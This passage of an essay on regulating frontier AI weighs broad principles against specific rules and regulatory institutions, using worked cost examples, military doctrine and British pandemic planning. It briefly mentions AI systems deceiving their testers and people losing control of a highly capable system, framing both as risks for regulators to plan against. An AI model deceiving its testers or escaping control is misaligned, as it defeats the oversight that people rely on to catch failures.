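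Rules typically cost more to create, because the subject has to be studied first. Standards tend to cost more to use, because companies have to work out what they mean and courts have to apply them to past conduct. A government pays for the writing once, but companies and courts pay for interpretation each time the law applies, so the choice depends heavily on how often that happens. If a rule costs R to write and r per use, and a standard costs S to write and s per use, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). For example, suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours of expert work to write and one hour per use, and a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten per use. The rule becomes cheaper after 900 / 9 = 100 uses. A speed limit passes that point within minutes, but a rule about an accident that happens once in a generation may never reach it.

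Rare failures therefore seem to suit a broad principle, and nobody can write a specific rule for a failure that nobody has described, however much they spend. But which approach is cheaper depends on how often people consult the law, which can be far more often than anything goes wrong. A frontier developer has to consider its duty whenever it trains a model, releases one or connects one to a new tool. If each decision needs lawyers and outside experts, a vague duty becomes the more expensive option even if no catastrophe ever happens. It would then be cheaper to write rules for recurring steps, such as a rule on who may copy a model's weights, and keep the principle for everything else.

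Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a law's content when they can find out at little expense what the law requires. A standard may therefore do little to prevent unknown failures, although it is an inexpensive way to cover rare ones in law. A company cannot look up, and often cannot guess, which precaution a court will later say it should have taken against a danger nobody had described. In such a case, the duty mainly leads to compensation after the harm. Kolt gives the example of attackers who exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, cause a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks or worse, and set off a war. No payment could make up for that, and a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

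A broad principle can do more by encouraging precautions that are useful whatever goes wrong. A company that keeps good records, can shut its system down quickly and tells the authorities when something odd happens is better prepared for most failures. A court could find a company careless for having no way to shut its system down, even if nobody had foreseen why it would need to.

### Starting broad and specifying later

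The fullest version of the proposal is in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and independent parties would closely oversee how companies comply, and governments would urgently build the capacity to regulate. Over time, the requirements would probably become more specific, for example by setting the protocol companies must use to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

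The right level of detail may differ between requirements, and some could be rules from the start. The proposal examines nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations, security for model weights, identifiers for AI-generated material and audits of training data.

Their advice depends on seven assumptions, which they state openly:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
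- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that an approach with more rules might be better for someone who rejects these assumptions. Some of the assumptions are also in tension. If developers know the most about safety but their interests differ somewhat from the public's, they should choose the methods and someone else should check their work. But the regulators who would check it have limited expertise. The scheme therefore relies on the claim that judging a company's practices is easier than writing rules for them.

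That is plausible, since checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding one. But a safety plan is harder to check, because nobody can tell from reading it whether the tests would catch a failure that no one is looking for. Inexperienced officials might approve the best-written plan. Schuett and colleagues therefore have good reason to ask for regulatory capacity, which makes their proposal for principles also a proposal for an institution. The main difference from Winter and Bullock's proposal is that companies would already have a binding duty while the government was hiring.

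Even the broadest duty must specify fairly exactly whom it binds. A company has to know before it trains a model whether the law applies, but it may not know until afterwards what the model can do. Lawmakers have therefore mostly based the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. Schuett and colleagues note that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, so they describe such thresholds as an initial filter, with risk assessments used to determine which companies have further duties. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the duty will not cover it however well the duty is worded, so a broad principle can fail through misspecification too.

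Kaplow's argument suggests replacing part of a principle with a rule when the same question has come up so often that writing down the answer takes less work than working it out again. The answer must also have stopped changing. Specialists' advice on whether to put safety research in training data would have failed that test, because many of them reversed it within about three years.

### How a duty can lose its force

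Vague duties are hard to enforce. A regulator who accuses a company of taking too little care has to show what enough care would have been, and the company has more engineers and knows its own systems better. Lawmakers can make enforcement easier by requiring a safety case, a document in which the company gives its evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The company then has to make its argument before anything goes wrong, and after a disaster investigators can compare what it claimed with what it did. The regulator still has to understand the company's argument but doesn't have to construct it.

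Companies also tend to read vague duties in their own favour. A developer with a release date and a competitor a few weeks behind is likely to decide that reasonable care means what it already does. If its competitors decide the same, they can all call it industry practice. Britain's principles-based bank supervision before 2008 raised similar concerns. Outside auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, make self-serving readings harder to defend. Judges can also reject an industry's habits. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court faulted the owner of two tugboats for not equipping them with working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tug owners did not supply them either.

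A badly chosen hedge can leave almost nothing to enforce. If a company must "take reasonable care", a judge decides what is reasonable. If it must "take the measures it considers appropriate", the company decides, and it can hardly breach the duty except by considering nothing. (Britain's five AI principles raise a different problem, since they have no statute of their own behind them.)

The most important hedge for unknown failure modes is probably "reasonably foreseeable". Drafters like it because punishing a company for something nobody could have known seems unfair, but the phrase, read strictly, excludes every failure that nobody has described. Common-law courts are usually less strict and ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. After the warning of 1898, an asbestos manufacturer could hardly have called lung damage unforeseeable, and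 a court might have counted a newly discovered cancer as the same general kind of harm. A CFC manufacturer would have had a much better defence before 1974.

A duty with this qualification therefore works best against hazards that somebody has described and everyone has ignored, because the warning is evidence against the company. To cover other hazards, lawmakers could make companies pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. That would close the gap in the wording, but it would also make companies pay for harms they could not have prevented and may discourage some useful products.

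### Kolt's principles for regulators

Kolt's five principles are meant to guide the people who design regulation, not to impose duties on developers. They concern "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for unexpected events with extreme effects that seem explainable afterwards. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm to society, use varied strategies that do not all fail together, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new methods, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He presents these as neglected features, not as a complete framework.

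He recommends funding automated auditing tools, because laws that require a human to oversee AI decisions may become unaffordable once systems make very many decisions at high speed. As an example of how to test new methods, he imagines a bounty scheme for people who find flaws in high-risk systems. Officials would randomly assign the bounty hunters to different rewards and compare their findings with those from ordinary incident reports. They would then plant flaws to see whether anyone caught them.

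That experiment, like most of Kolt's programme, needs a body with staff and money, not just a statute. But his argument for variety is also a good reason to have a duty that victims can enforce in court. He quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator comes to prefer uniformity and to share the goals of established firms. A victim's lawsuit does not depend on an agency's budget or its director's courage. If an agency missed 40% of failures, the courts missed 50%, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 20% would get past both. In practice their mistakes would be partly related, because officials and victims both depend on what the company reveals.

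Giving more weight to the worst outcomes does not determine how much to regulate. Kolt rejects putting safety above everything else because doing without a technology also means losing its benefits, such as scientific discoveries. He accepts that the largest harms and benefits may be impossible to quantify, so how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes remains a matter of judgement.

### A worked comparison

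A hypothetical example helps show what the choice between a principle and an institution depends on. Suppose an AI failure does 10 units of harm a month for 12 months if nobody responds, for a total of 120 units.

A principle costs 2 units. Nobody knows in advance which failure will occur, but if the principle applies to 60% of the possible failures and cuts their harm by 40% from the first day, it removes an average of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the harm. The expected total of cost and remaining harm is then 2 + 0.76 × 120 = 93.2 units.

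An institution adds 1 unit to the total and prevents no harm until its staff notice the failure and act, which takes d months. The harm until then is 10d. The staff then remove 80% of the remaining harm, which leaves 2 units a month. The total is 1 + 10d + 2(12 − d) = 25 + 8d. With a three-month delay, this is 49, a little over half the principle's total. The two totals are equal at a delay of about 8.5 months. But if all the harm falls on the first day, the staff act too late to prevent any of it, so the institution's total is 121 and the principle's is lower.

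The result therefore depends mostly on the response delay and how early the harm arrives, but also on the principle's assumed effectiveness. With a three-month delay, the principle prevents more harm than the institution only if more than about 61% of the harm falls on the first day, assuming the rest is spread evenly. If the harm is steady, the principle would have to remove about 61% of it on average, instead of the assumed 24%, to match an institution that responds in three months.

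The costs of 1 and 2 units, which hardly matter if the failure is certain, matter a good deal if it is unlikely. If the chance of failure is one in twenty, the principle's expected total is about 6.6 units and the institution's is 2.4 plus its running cost. The institution is then the better choice only if it costs less than about 4.2 units to run. The example assumes a running cost of 1, which favors the institution, since a staff of engineers usually costs a government more than a paragraph in a statute.

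The example also treats the principle and the institution as separate, which is hard to justify. The 80% figure depends on officials having legal grounds to order changes, which a principle may provide. The 40% figure depends on companies expecting someone to enforce the duty. If a government has both, and each removes its share of whatever harm the other leaves, a three-month delay gives a total of 3 + 0.76 × 48, or about 39.5, which is better than either alone.

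### Choosing across many futures

Under deep uncertainty, people will not agree on numbers like these. *Robust decision making* is the formal method behind the advice to test policies on thousands of computer-generated scenarios. Analysts find the conditions in which a policy does badly, such as sudden harm combined with a slow regulator, and revise the policy to cope with them. They often measure *regret*, the difference between a policy's result in a particular future and the result of the best available policy for that future. They look for a policy with tolerable regret in every scenario, even if it is seldom the best.

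Four futures are enough to show the method on the invented numbers. The table gives total costs, so lower is better.

| Future | Principle | Institution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm, 3-month delay | 93.2 | 49 | 39.5 |
| Steady harm, 10-month delay | 93.2 | 105 | 82.0 |
| All harm on the first day | 93.2 | 121 | 94.2 |
| Steady harm, 3-month delay, duty does not apply | 122 | 49 | 51 |
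| **Largest regret** | **73** | **27.8** | **2** |

The principle does worst when its wording doesn't cover the failure, and the institution does worst when the harm is sudden. Having both is the best option in only two of the four futures, but it is the robust choice because it is always within 2 units of the best.

It has the lowest total partly because the example gives it a low cost and assumes that the duty does not interfere with the institution's work. Yet companies that fear lawsuits may tell the regulator less. If that made officials take six months to respond instead of three, the total for both would rise from 39.5 to 57.7, worse than the 49 for the institution alone. A delay of a little over a month and a half would cancel the benefit. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring victims from using companies' safety reports in court, but that would weaken one of the main reasons for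 having a duty.

*Dynamic adaptive planning* adds a procedure for changing course. The government adopts a policy and writes down the conditions under which the policy would fail. It then chooses indicators for officials to monitor, called signposts, and makes an if-then commitment about the law itself by deciding in advance what to change when a signpost reaches a set level. This would give some structure to the "humility and continuous learning" that Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, want to guide AI regulation. For Schuett and colleagues' move from principles to rules, a signpost might be the number of companies that have asked the regulator the same question. Another could be how long the regulator took to respond to recent incidents. If these delays kept growing, the government could put more effort into checks before release.

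Good signposts are hard to find because they have to react to real trouble early enough to leave time for a response, without constant false alarms. Where companies or governments keep bad news secret, a signpost may move only when it is too late to prepare. Most signposts also track dangers that somebody has already thought of. For unknown failure modes, a regulator could instead count the incident reports that fit none of the categories on its form. A rise in that number would not show what was wrong, but it would give officials a reason to read those reports first.

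## Military doctrine and where the comparison with AI fails

Counting reports of strange incidents helps only if the people who read them can change what they do. Armies have long faced this problem, because they spend years preparing for wars that turn out differently than expected.

In MIRI's 2013 discussion of planning for AI, the reader who proposed adding failed military planning to the list gave naval rams as the example. In 1866 an Austrian ironclad sank an Italian one by ramming it, and for about thirty years the major navies treated the ram as a main weapon of their battleships. No ironclad ever sank an enemy ironclad that way again, although several ships accidentally rammed others in their own navy. The navies had generalised from one battle, in which the Italian ship had damaged steering and could hardly move. Meanwhile guns improved until ships seldom got close enough to ram.

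As a counterpoint, the same reader quoted Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War, as saying that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". If Eisenhower was right, MIRI could gain from thinking through what to do about AI even if it never used any of the resulting ideas.

That wording comes from Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, who quoted it in a 1962 book, according to the quotation collection WIST (2010). According to the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower's own words in a speech on 14 November 1957 were "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which he said he had heard long ago in the Army. The Quotive Corner, a podcast about quotations, mentions a 1950 letter in which Eisenhower credited the saying to an unnamed soldier.

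Eisenhower illustrated the saying with a story, which Hely (2019) retells in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything*. Before the First World War, American instructors trained officers on maps of Alsace-Lorraine, on the border of France and Germany. Reformers decided the region was irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States. A few years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. Eisenhower's point was that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not follow the plan, though the story is an odd illustration because the discarded maps showed the right place. He added that people who have not been planning cannot even start work intelligently when an emergency comes. His listeners were business executives who had agreed to fill government posts in a national emergency, much like the reserve corps that Winter and Bullock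 suggest for AI.

Planning leaves behind, among other things, *doctrine*, an organisation's teaching, agreed in advance, on how its members will act. A plan covers one operation, whereas doctrine covers how to fight in general, so an army can have a bad plan and a good doctrine, or the reverse.

### France in 1940

The usual explanation for France's defeat is its reliance on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border. *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, gives this explanation too, but also says French doctrine was based on a misreading of the First World War.

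The forts did roughly what their builders intended. They discouraged a direct attack across the border, and most of the large ones were still holding out when France signed the armistice. The German army mainly went round them, through the Ardennes forest, and reached the Channel ten days after the invasion began. French commanders had expected the main attack further north and sent their best mobile troops into Belgium to meet it. Their plan was seriously mistaken, but armies have recovered from bad plans when they could change them fast enough.

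French doctrine made that very difficult. According to the British Army's *Army Doctrine Primer* (2011), the French prepared for "methodical battle", in which senior commanders controlled events and expected strict obedience. They planned to halt an attacker with concentrated artillery, slow any breakthrough by placing local reserves in front of it, and attack only after building up superior numbers. They had few radios, so orders travelled by telephone, which the enemy could cut off, or by messenger, which was so slow that senior officers soon lost touch with the fighting.

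The doctrine made some sense, because hasty attacks had killed enormous numbers of French soldiers in the previous war and close control suited conscripts with little training. But it worked only if the enemy allowed time for each step. At Sedan, German infantry crossed the river Meuse on the afternoon of 13 May. The French counter-attack with tanks began only the next morning, at about the time the first German tanks were crossing.

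German officers learned to command one level above their own rank, so that they could take over in a crisis, and to act on their commander's intention even when this went beyond their orders. This improvisation depended on shared training. Marginal Revolution's *Adaptation Under Fire* (2020) quotes a book by David Barno, a retired American general, and the security scholar Nora Bensahel on how the German army regularly practised this style of command in peacetime. Officers criticised each other's performance in exercises without regard for embarrassment or careers. A lieutenant could act alone because his neighbours had learned the same methods and could guess what he would do.

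The British Army has since adopted delegated command, so it has a reason to favour this account of 1940. Delegation made the German army quicker in battle, but it did not correct its leaders' larger errors, such as the decision to invade the Soviet Union.

### The Pentomic divisions

In the 1950s the US Army tried hard not to prepare for the last war. Its planners expected the next one to involve nuclear weapons small enough for a battlefield, so they replaced each division's regiments with five "battle groups", which would spread out so that one bomb could not destroy too many of them. According to Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, the battle groups in these "Pentomic" divisions proved too small for prolonged fighting, and the scattered command posts could not direct them effectively. He says the episode lasted nearly a decade, during which the army was less ready for the wars it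 might actually have to fight.

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer who now works for an advocacy group, tells the story to argue against reorganising the American military around AI. He overstates his case when he claims that the United States soon gave up using tactical nuclear weapons, since it kept thousands of them in Europe for decades. The planners correctly expected the weapons to exist but misjudged the war in which soldiers would use them. Arrhenius's climate forecast had gone wrong in much the same way. Someone who correctly predicts what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 could still be quite wrong about how they will cause harm.

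The army also wanted to look modern, and a division with its own atomic weapons helped it do so at a time when Eisenhower's government was cutting the army's budget while spending on nuclear bombers and missiles. The historian David Morgan-Owen argues that Britain's armed forces have put vague pictures of future war into their doctrine in a way that entrenches their own role. An AI agency charged with preparing for unknown failures would face the same temptation. It could favor imagined hazards that need more staff, and nobody could show that those hazards are unimportant.

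Plummer adds later disappointments, including Future Combat Systems, an army programme for automated and unmanned units that cost tens of billions of dollars before the government cancelled it. All his cases are failures, which makes them as unreliable a guide to the odds as MIRI's list of famous predictions. The German army had also reorganised around new technology before 1940, forming tank divisions with radios, and that worked extremely well. Plummer instead recommends trying AI systems in many small field experiments, having independent testers attack them, and replacing the Pentagon's old computers so that it could move quickly if the technology proved effective. This is close to what Winter and Bullock want from civilian government. Part of his case rests on how unreliable AI systems were in late 2025, and will become outdated sooner than the historical part.

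### Israel in October 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli tank crews faced Egyptian infantry with large numbers of guided anti-tank missiles, and Israeli pilots faced a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles. Israel had already lost aircraft to anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal in 1970, and its intelligence officers knew about the anti-tank missiles. But after the quick victory of 1967, commanders had come to rely on tanks attacking with little infantry or artillery support, and on aircraft to make up for the lack of artillery. The missiles were therefore a known but ignored hazard, like asbestos after 1898.

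The tank crews adapted within days. An Egyptian soldier had to steer his missile by hand through a wire, which took twenty seconds or more at long range. So crews learned to watch for the launch, move, and fire towards him to spoil his aim. Commanders brought infantry and mortars back alongside the tanks. On 14 October Israeli forces destroyed more than 200 Egyptian tanks in a single day, and the following night they began crossing the canal.

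The air force did much worse. It had a detailed plan for destroying the missile sites, but on the second day commanders broke off the Egyptian part of it to help the hard-pressed northern front. They then attacked the Syrian sites with out-of-date information and lost six aircraft while destroying one missile battery. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in under three weeks. In the south, it was largely ground troops who relieved the air force, by crossing the canal and overrunning missile sites. The air force did not fully solve the problem until 1982, when it destroyed Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon within hours and with almost no losses. Israel's response delay was therefore days for one weapon and nine years for the other, even though the two weapons were similar and surprised it on the same day. Tank crews could fix their problem by behaving differently, while the air force also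 needed new equipment and new intelligence.

*Adaptation under Fire*, the Australian Army Research Centre's review of Barno and Bensahel's book, notes that they compare Israeli with Egyptian doctrine and stress initiative over starting with an accurate doctrine. Egypt's army is a useful test of that view. It had rehearsed the canal crossing in great detail, and its plan worked very well for the first few days. It suffered the losses of 14 October when its tanks advanced beyond the ground they had prepared for. Detailed instructions worked well for a task that Egypt's generals understood thoroughly, and they would also work well for a regulator guarding against the theft of model weights.

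### Getting it right quickly

The historian Michael Howard gave the best-known statement of the theory in a 1973 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute in London. He was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on was wrong, and that "it does not matter that they have got it wrong". What mattered was "their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". (The British Army and Gray, in *Air Power and Joint Doctrine*, quote the lecture in slightly different words, but these phrases appear in both.)

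Howard also said that doctrine must not be "too badly wrong", since an army has to adapt in time to avoid defeat, as Greenwald (2021) recalls in a review. People who quote Howard often leave out this condition. Peter Gray, a Royal Air Force officer, goes further, suggesting that armed forces no longer have the luxury of getting doctrine wrong. NATO's planners in the Cold War had to prepare for only two versions of the threat, an attack with little warning or a slow build-up of tension. Because so many kinds of conflict have been possible since then, he thinks doctrine needs to be up to date before the fighting starts.

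The Israeli officer Meir Finkel developed Howard's idea in *On Flexibility*, a study of how armies recover from surprise weapons and methods, including in the 1973 war. He argues that armies should put less effort into predicting the next battlefield and more into recovering from surprise. For this they need a balanced doctrine that junior officers feel free to question, units and equipment that can take on new uses, commanders with practice in coping with the unexpected, and a fast way to spread lessons. An AI agency could copy most of this. For example, it could rotate engineers between teams and let a junior tester challenge the official account of what a model can do.

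*Mission command* is the modern name for the German practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them choose the method. Such an instruction resembles a general principle, but it also needs an institution, the army, to train subordinates to judge well. Armies that use mission command therefore combine principles and institutions rather than choosing between them.

*Capabilities-based planning*, which the Pentagon adopted in 2001, focuses on how an enemy might fight rather than who the enemy is or where the war will be. Planners ask, for example, whether their forces could cope with missiles, cyber-attacks or an enemy who hides among civilians. The equivalent for AI is to ask what dangerous things a system could do, whichever company built it, such as breaking into computers or deceiving its testers. This takes fewer guesses than forecasting particular accidents. But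 somebody still has to list the capabilities, and the method gives weak guidance on what to leave out, because almost any purchase helps against some possible enemy.

Jeff DeGraff, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would rely much more on adaptable minds than on plans, and would use doctrine "as a lens—not a law". One of his examples is the video-call company Zoom, which he says adapted when COVID-19 arrived. But Zoom already sold the product that people suddenly wanted, so the example shows little about adaptation. His suggestion that trainers interrupt exercises with surprises, such as an ally dropping out halfway through, is more useful and costs almost nothing.

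Historically, doctrine played a larger part than he suggests. Japan drove the British and Indian forces out of Burma in 1942, in the longest retreat in British military history. At first, units learned from their own mistakes, but nobody collected the lessons. In June 1943 a committee began to analyse them, and the army then spread them through pamphlets and a training system. By 1945, according to the British Army, the new tactics were second nature, and troops who used them often beat larger Japanese forces. Part of the army's flexibility was writing down what it learned and teaching it to everyone.

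A doctrine broad enough to survive surprise can take a long time to write. After Vietnam, the US Army needed 13 years and three versions of its main manual to arrive at AirLand Battle, which AUSA calls "right enough". The doctrine worked well against Iraq in 1991, partly because, according to an official study, it was a way of thinking rather than a rigid set of rules. According to the AUSA essay, this praise is too generous, because the manual was based on the assumption that a friendly government would look after the civilian population, which fails when the aim is to replace the government. Plummer is harsher and thinks the doctrine's ideas about deep strikes suited only one region. So even a deliberately general doctrine rested on unstated assumptions about the next war. A duty of care can probably rest on them too, such as the assumption that the company that trained a model still controls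 it.

Palazzo, in *From Moltke to bin Laden*, argues that flawed doctrine has repeatedly led to defeat and that officers loyal to doctrine tend to overlook its limits. Both claims seem right. The armies that adapted well had a strong shared doctrine and had practised criticising it.

### Slow institutions behind quick soldiers

*Falling into the Adaptation Gap* (Barno and Bensahel, 2020) uses the term *adaptation gap* for the difference between the war an army predicts and the war it gets. It reports that American front-line units in Iraq and Afghanistan generally closed this gap well. When roadside bombs began killing soldiers in Iraq, maintenance shops started making improvised armour, and the best designs spread quickly. Apache helicopters were meant for attacks far behind enemy lines, but crews in Afghanistan worked out how to use them to support troops in the mountains.

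The record was poor at higher levels. Improvised armour could not stop the larger bombs, but the Army and the Marine Corps resisted buying better-protected vehicles for several years, until the defence secretary, Robert Gates, intervened. The Army also repeatedly refused to buy intelligence software that the Marines had used successfully, because it threatened the Army's own programme. In both cases, the people nearest the danger knew what was wrong but lacked the authority to buy what they needed.

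This matters for the proposal to build government capacity. An AI agency might hire excellent engineers who spot a new failure within days, then lose a year while other officials argue over the budget or protect their own projects. Counting the agency's experts would not reveal this risk. A better test would be an exercise that measures how long a junior engineer's finding takes to reach someone who can act on it.

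### How far regulators resemble armies

None of these writers set out to compare armies with the regulators of AI companies, so most of the comparison is inferred from their cases.

An army can train its officers for years, choose whom to promote and dismiss anyone who ignores its doctrine. An AI regulator directs companies that choose their own staff and want to release their products. Mission command works because subordinates mostly want what their commander wants, but few companies would go beyond a regulator's written order to serve the regulator's aims. Of the differences between the two cases, this one most weakens the argument for governing AI by stating aims and trusting people to pursue them. It is a difference of degree, since an army can also contain people with other interests, such as procurement officers who block software to protect their own programme. It also applies much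 less within the agency, where a director can delegate to trained staff much as a colonel does.

Armies usually rehearse against a known type of opponent. Even the surprises of 1973 came from tanks, aircraft and infantry, and from countries Israel had fought before. AI regulators have no such stable picture of what they will face, and Gray's complaint about the end of the Cold War applies even more strongly to them. But they can learn from experience more often than Howard's generals could. An army may go decades without a major war and get almost no evidence on whether its doctrine works, while people use AI systems every day and minor failures happen all the time. A regulator that collects reports of these failures gets constant practice with minor ones, though perhaps little with the worst ones.

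The theory of recovering from surprise applies only if someone survives to recover. The British and Indian forces could retreat a thousand miles from Burma and rebuild, and Britain survived the fall of France because the Channel stopped the German tanks. France had no such room and lost within six weeks. Many AI failures, such as a wave of fraud or a flawed medical system, would leave time to learn. Some researchers fear others that would allow no second attempt, such as losing control of a system far more capable than people. Whether such a failure is possible is disputed, and military history cannot settle the question. If it is possible, Howard's advice does not cover it, because he made that advice conditional on the first mistake not being fatal. Precautions against that kind of failure, such as limits on what a company may build or where it may run a system, would help only if they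 were already in force when it happened.

Courts constrain regulators more than they constrain generals. When an agency orders a company to stop, the company can ask a judge to suspend the order, and the agency may have to prove a danger it only partly understands. Lord Hope, a British judge, wrote that the armed forces should not have to prepare for or conduct active operations under threat of litigation, and Policy Exchange's *The Fog of Law* (2017) quotes him at the front. Yet he wrote this in *Smith and another v Ministry of Defence* (2014), as part of a Supreme Court majority that refused to dismiss claims by soldiers' families before trial. Some of the families had lost sons who were driving lightly armoured Land Rovers when roadside bombs killed them in Iraq, and they challenged the army's choice of equipment.

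The case concerned the same hazard that American generals had been slow to buy protective vehicles for. Lawsuits like this put pressure on an institution's slower decisions, such as what equipment to buy, and mostly leave decisions in battle alone. A legislature could make the same distinction for an AI agency. Short emergency orders would take effect at once, with a court hearing within days, while the agency's longer-term choices would be held to the usual standard. The military analogy supports this only loosely, because the agency would be using its power against citizens and companies instead of an enemy. That difference is a good reason to keep the orders brief.

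AI may also move faster than a chain of command. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes armed forces that now adopt AI in months, before writing doctrine or training people for it. An American project to recognise objects in drone video went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year, and Ukrainian developers have updated a battlefield system within days during the fighting. As an earlier warning, Kreps cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators found that the ship's computer system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps partly blames too little preparation for such conditions.

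Kreps's remedy is to settle more in advance. If a system is highly confident about a target, operators could act immediately. Medium confidence would require a human review, and low confidence would require more information. This specific rule saves people from having to ask permission. The equivalent in AI regulation would be to specify which official may order a halt and what evidence that official needs, which Winter and Bullock's proposal leaves out. Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the model version and the evidence behind it, so that investigators can reconstruct a mistake.

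Preparing only for the fastest disaster has its own dangers. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) reports that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. It cites an argument that this kind of planning led to weapons on hair-trigger alert and decision-making built entirely for speed, which made an accidental war more likely. Switching off an AI model by mistake is far easier to undo than launching a missile, so an AI agency can set a lower threshold for shutting one down. The threshold would need to be higher if hospitals or power stations depended on the model.

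The military analogy holds best for how an agency should run itself. The agency can hold surprise exercises, let junior staff criticise senior staff, write down what it learns, and decide beforehand who may act alone. But armies offer almost no guidance on how it should make a reluctant company obey.

### What the Iraq War suggests about the aftermath

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a different lesson from military history, about who gains power after a disaster. He offers his reading of the 2003 invasion of Iraq tentatively and says he is no expert on it.

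As Shlegeris tells it, one group of American conservatives had argued since 1997 for removing Saddam Hussein. Some of them got senior posts when George W. Bush became president, but they were only one faction among several, and Bush had campaigned against rebuilding other countries. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks left officials afraid of much larger ones, perhaps with smallpox. Iraq seemed to fit that fear because it was hostile and had once made chemical and biological weapons. This made it much easier for the faction to argue for the plan it already had. Shlegeris thinks that the invasion would not have happened without the attacks, and that the idea started with officials and the public followed.

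He infers that an AI disaster short of extinction could lead to policies that do not address what went wrong. If terrorists used AI to kill thousands of people, for example, power might pass to people who worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control. Their policies could be good or bad, and these people could also implement them badly, as the Bush administration did when it dismissed most of the Iraqi army and government.

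One war is weak evidence, and the United States also responded to the attacks directly, by invading Afghanistan, where the organisers were based. Shlegeris points out that COVID-19 produced no comparable leap to preparing for worse, and an AI accident might frighten people more as a disease does than as an attack does. Even so, the case complicates Watney's advice to have draft laws ready for when politicians act. A ready proposal has an advantage whether or not it fits the event, and its supporters have an incentive to say that it fits. Montgomery and Nelson connect Iraq with the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. Winter and Bullock's 5% argument is similar, although an unnecessary testing laboratory does far less damage than a war.

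A capable public body that could quickly establish and openly report what had happened should make it harder to use a disaster for another purpose. But the United States had large and expensive intelligence agencies in 2003, and they reported Iraqi weapons that did not exist. They were under political pressure and perhaps overcorrecting for having underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991. Because much of the evidence was secret, outsiders deferred to them. Whether an AI agency could do better would depend on how freely it could publish its findings and contradict the government that funds it.

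The State Department had also run a large planning project in 2002 on how to govern Iraq after Saddam Hussein, but the Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, mostly ignored it. Eisenhower had assumed that the people who planned would be the ones in charge when the emergency came.

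## Emergency plans for pandemics and nuclear accidents

Health ministries and nuclear power companies also prepare for emergencies that may not come for decades. Britain had a national pandemic plan when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but it was designed for a different disease. The Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan had defences against tsunamis, but they were built for a smaller one than the tsunami that struck in 2011. South Korean health officials and American nuclear engineers focused more on tasks that many kinds of emergency would require, such as testing people for a new infection or pumping water into an overheating reactor.

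### Britain's influenza plan

Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that Britain had been widely believed, at home and abroad, to be among the best prepared countries in the world. Its only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. The drafters assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For Britain's 2020 population of about 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. They also assumed that nobody could keep a new virus out or stop it spreading, so they planned how the country would cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and thought much less about how to prevent them.

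Officials had a separate scenario for new diseases other than influenza, but they based it on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that had barely affected Britain. In the 2019 risk assessment, an influenza pandemic would kill up to 820,000 people and a new disease of another kind would kill 200. Health workers could trace the contacts of a few patients with a disease like SARS, and England had eight beds in its new treatment centres for dangerous airborne infections. Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. It spread as widely as pandemic influenza, and nobody had planned to test, trace or quarantine people on that scale. Nobody had planned for a lockdown either, so the government had no guidelines on when to impose one or what to expect when it did so in March 2020.

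The health department had assumed that an influenza plan would work for other diseases too, which it summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy included three general principles, precaution, proportionality and flexibility, and Hallett approves of its aims. But nobody had worked out which measures would be proportionate to a disease that killed one patient in a thousand, or one in ten. Officials also lacked the laboratories and trained contact tracers they needed to be flexible. The government virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. Good principles did little without capacity, but this is only weak evidence against a duty of care for AI companies, because the British principles were a government's advice to itself and nobody could sue over them.

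Hallett finds that SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and so rejects the claim by some witnesses to the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan". In 2018 the World Health Organization had also added "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection nobody had yet seen, to its list of research priorities. The hazard was therefore closer to asbestos after 1898 than to CFCs before 1974.

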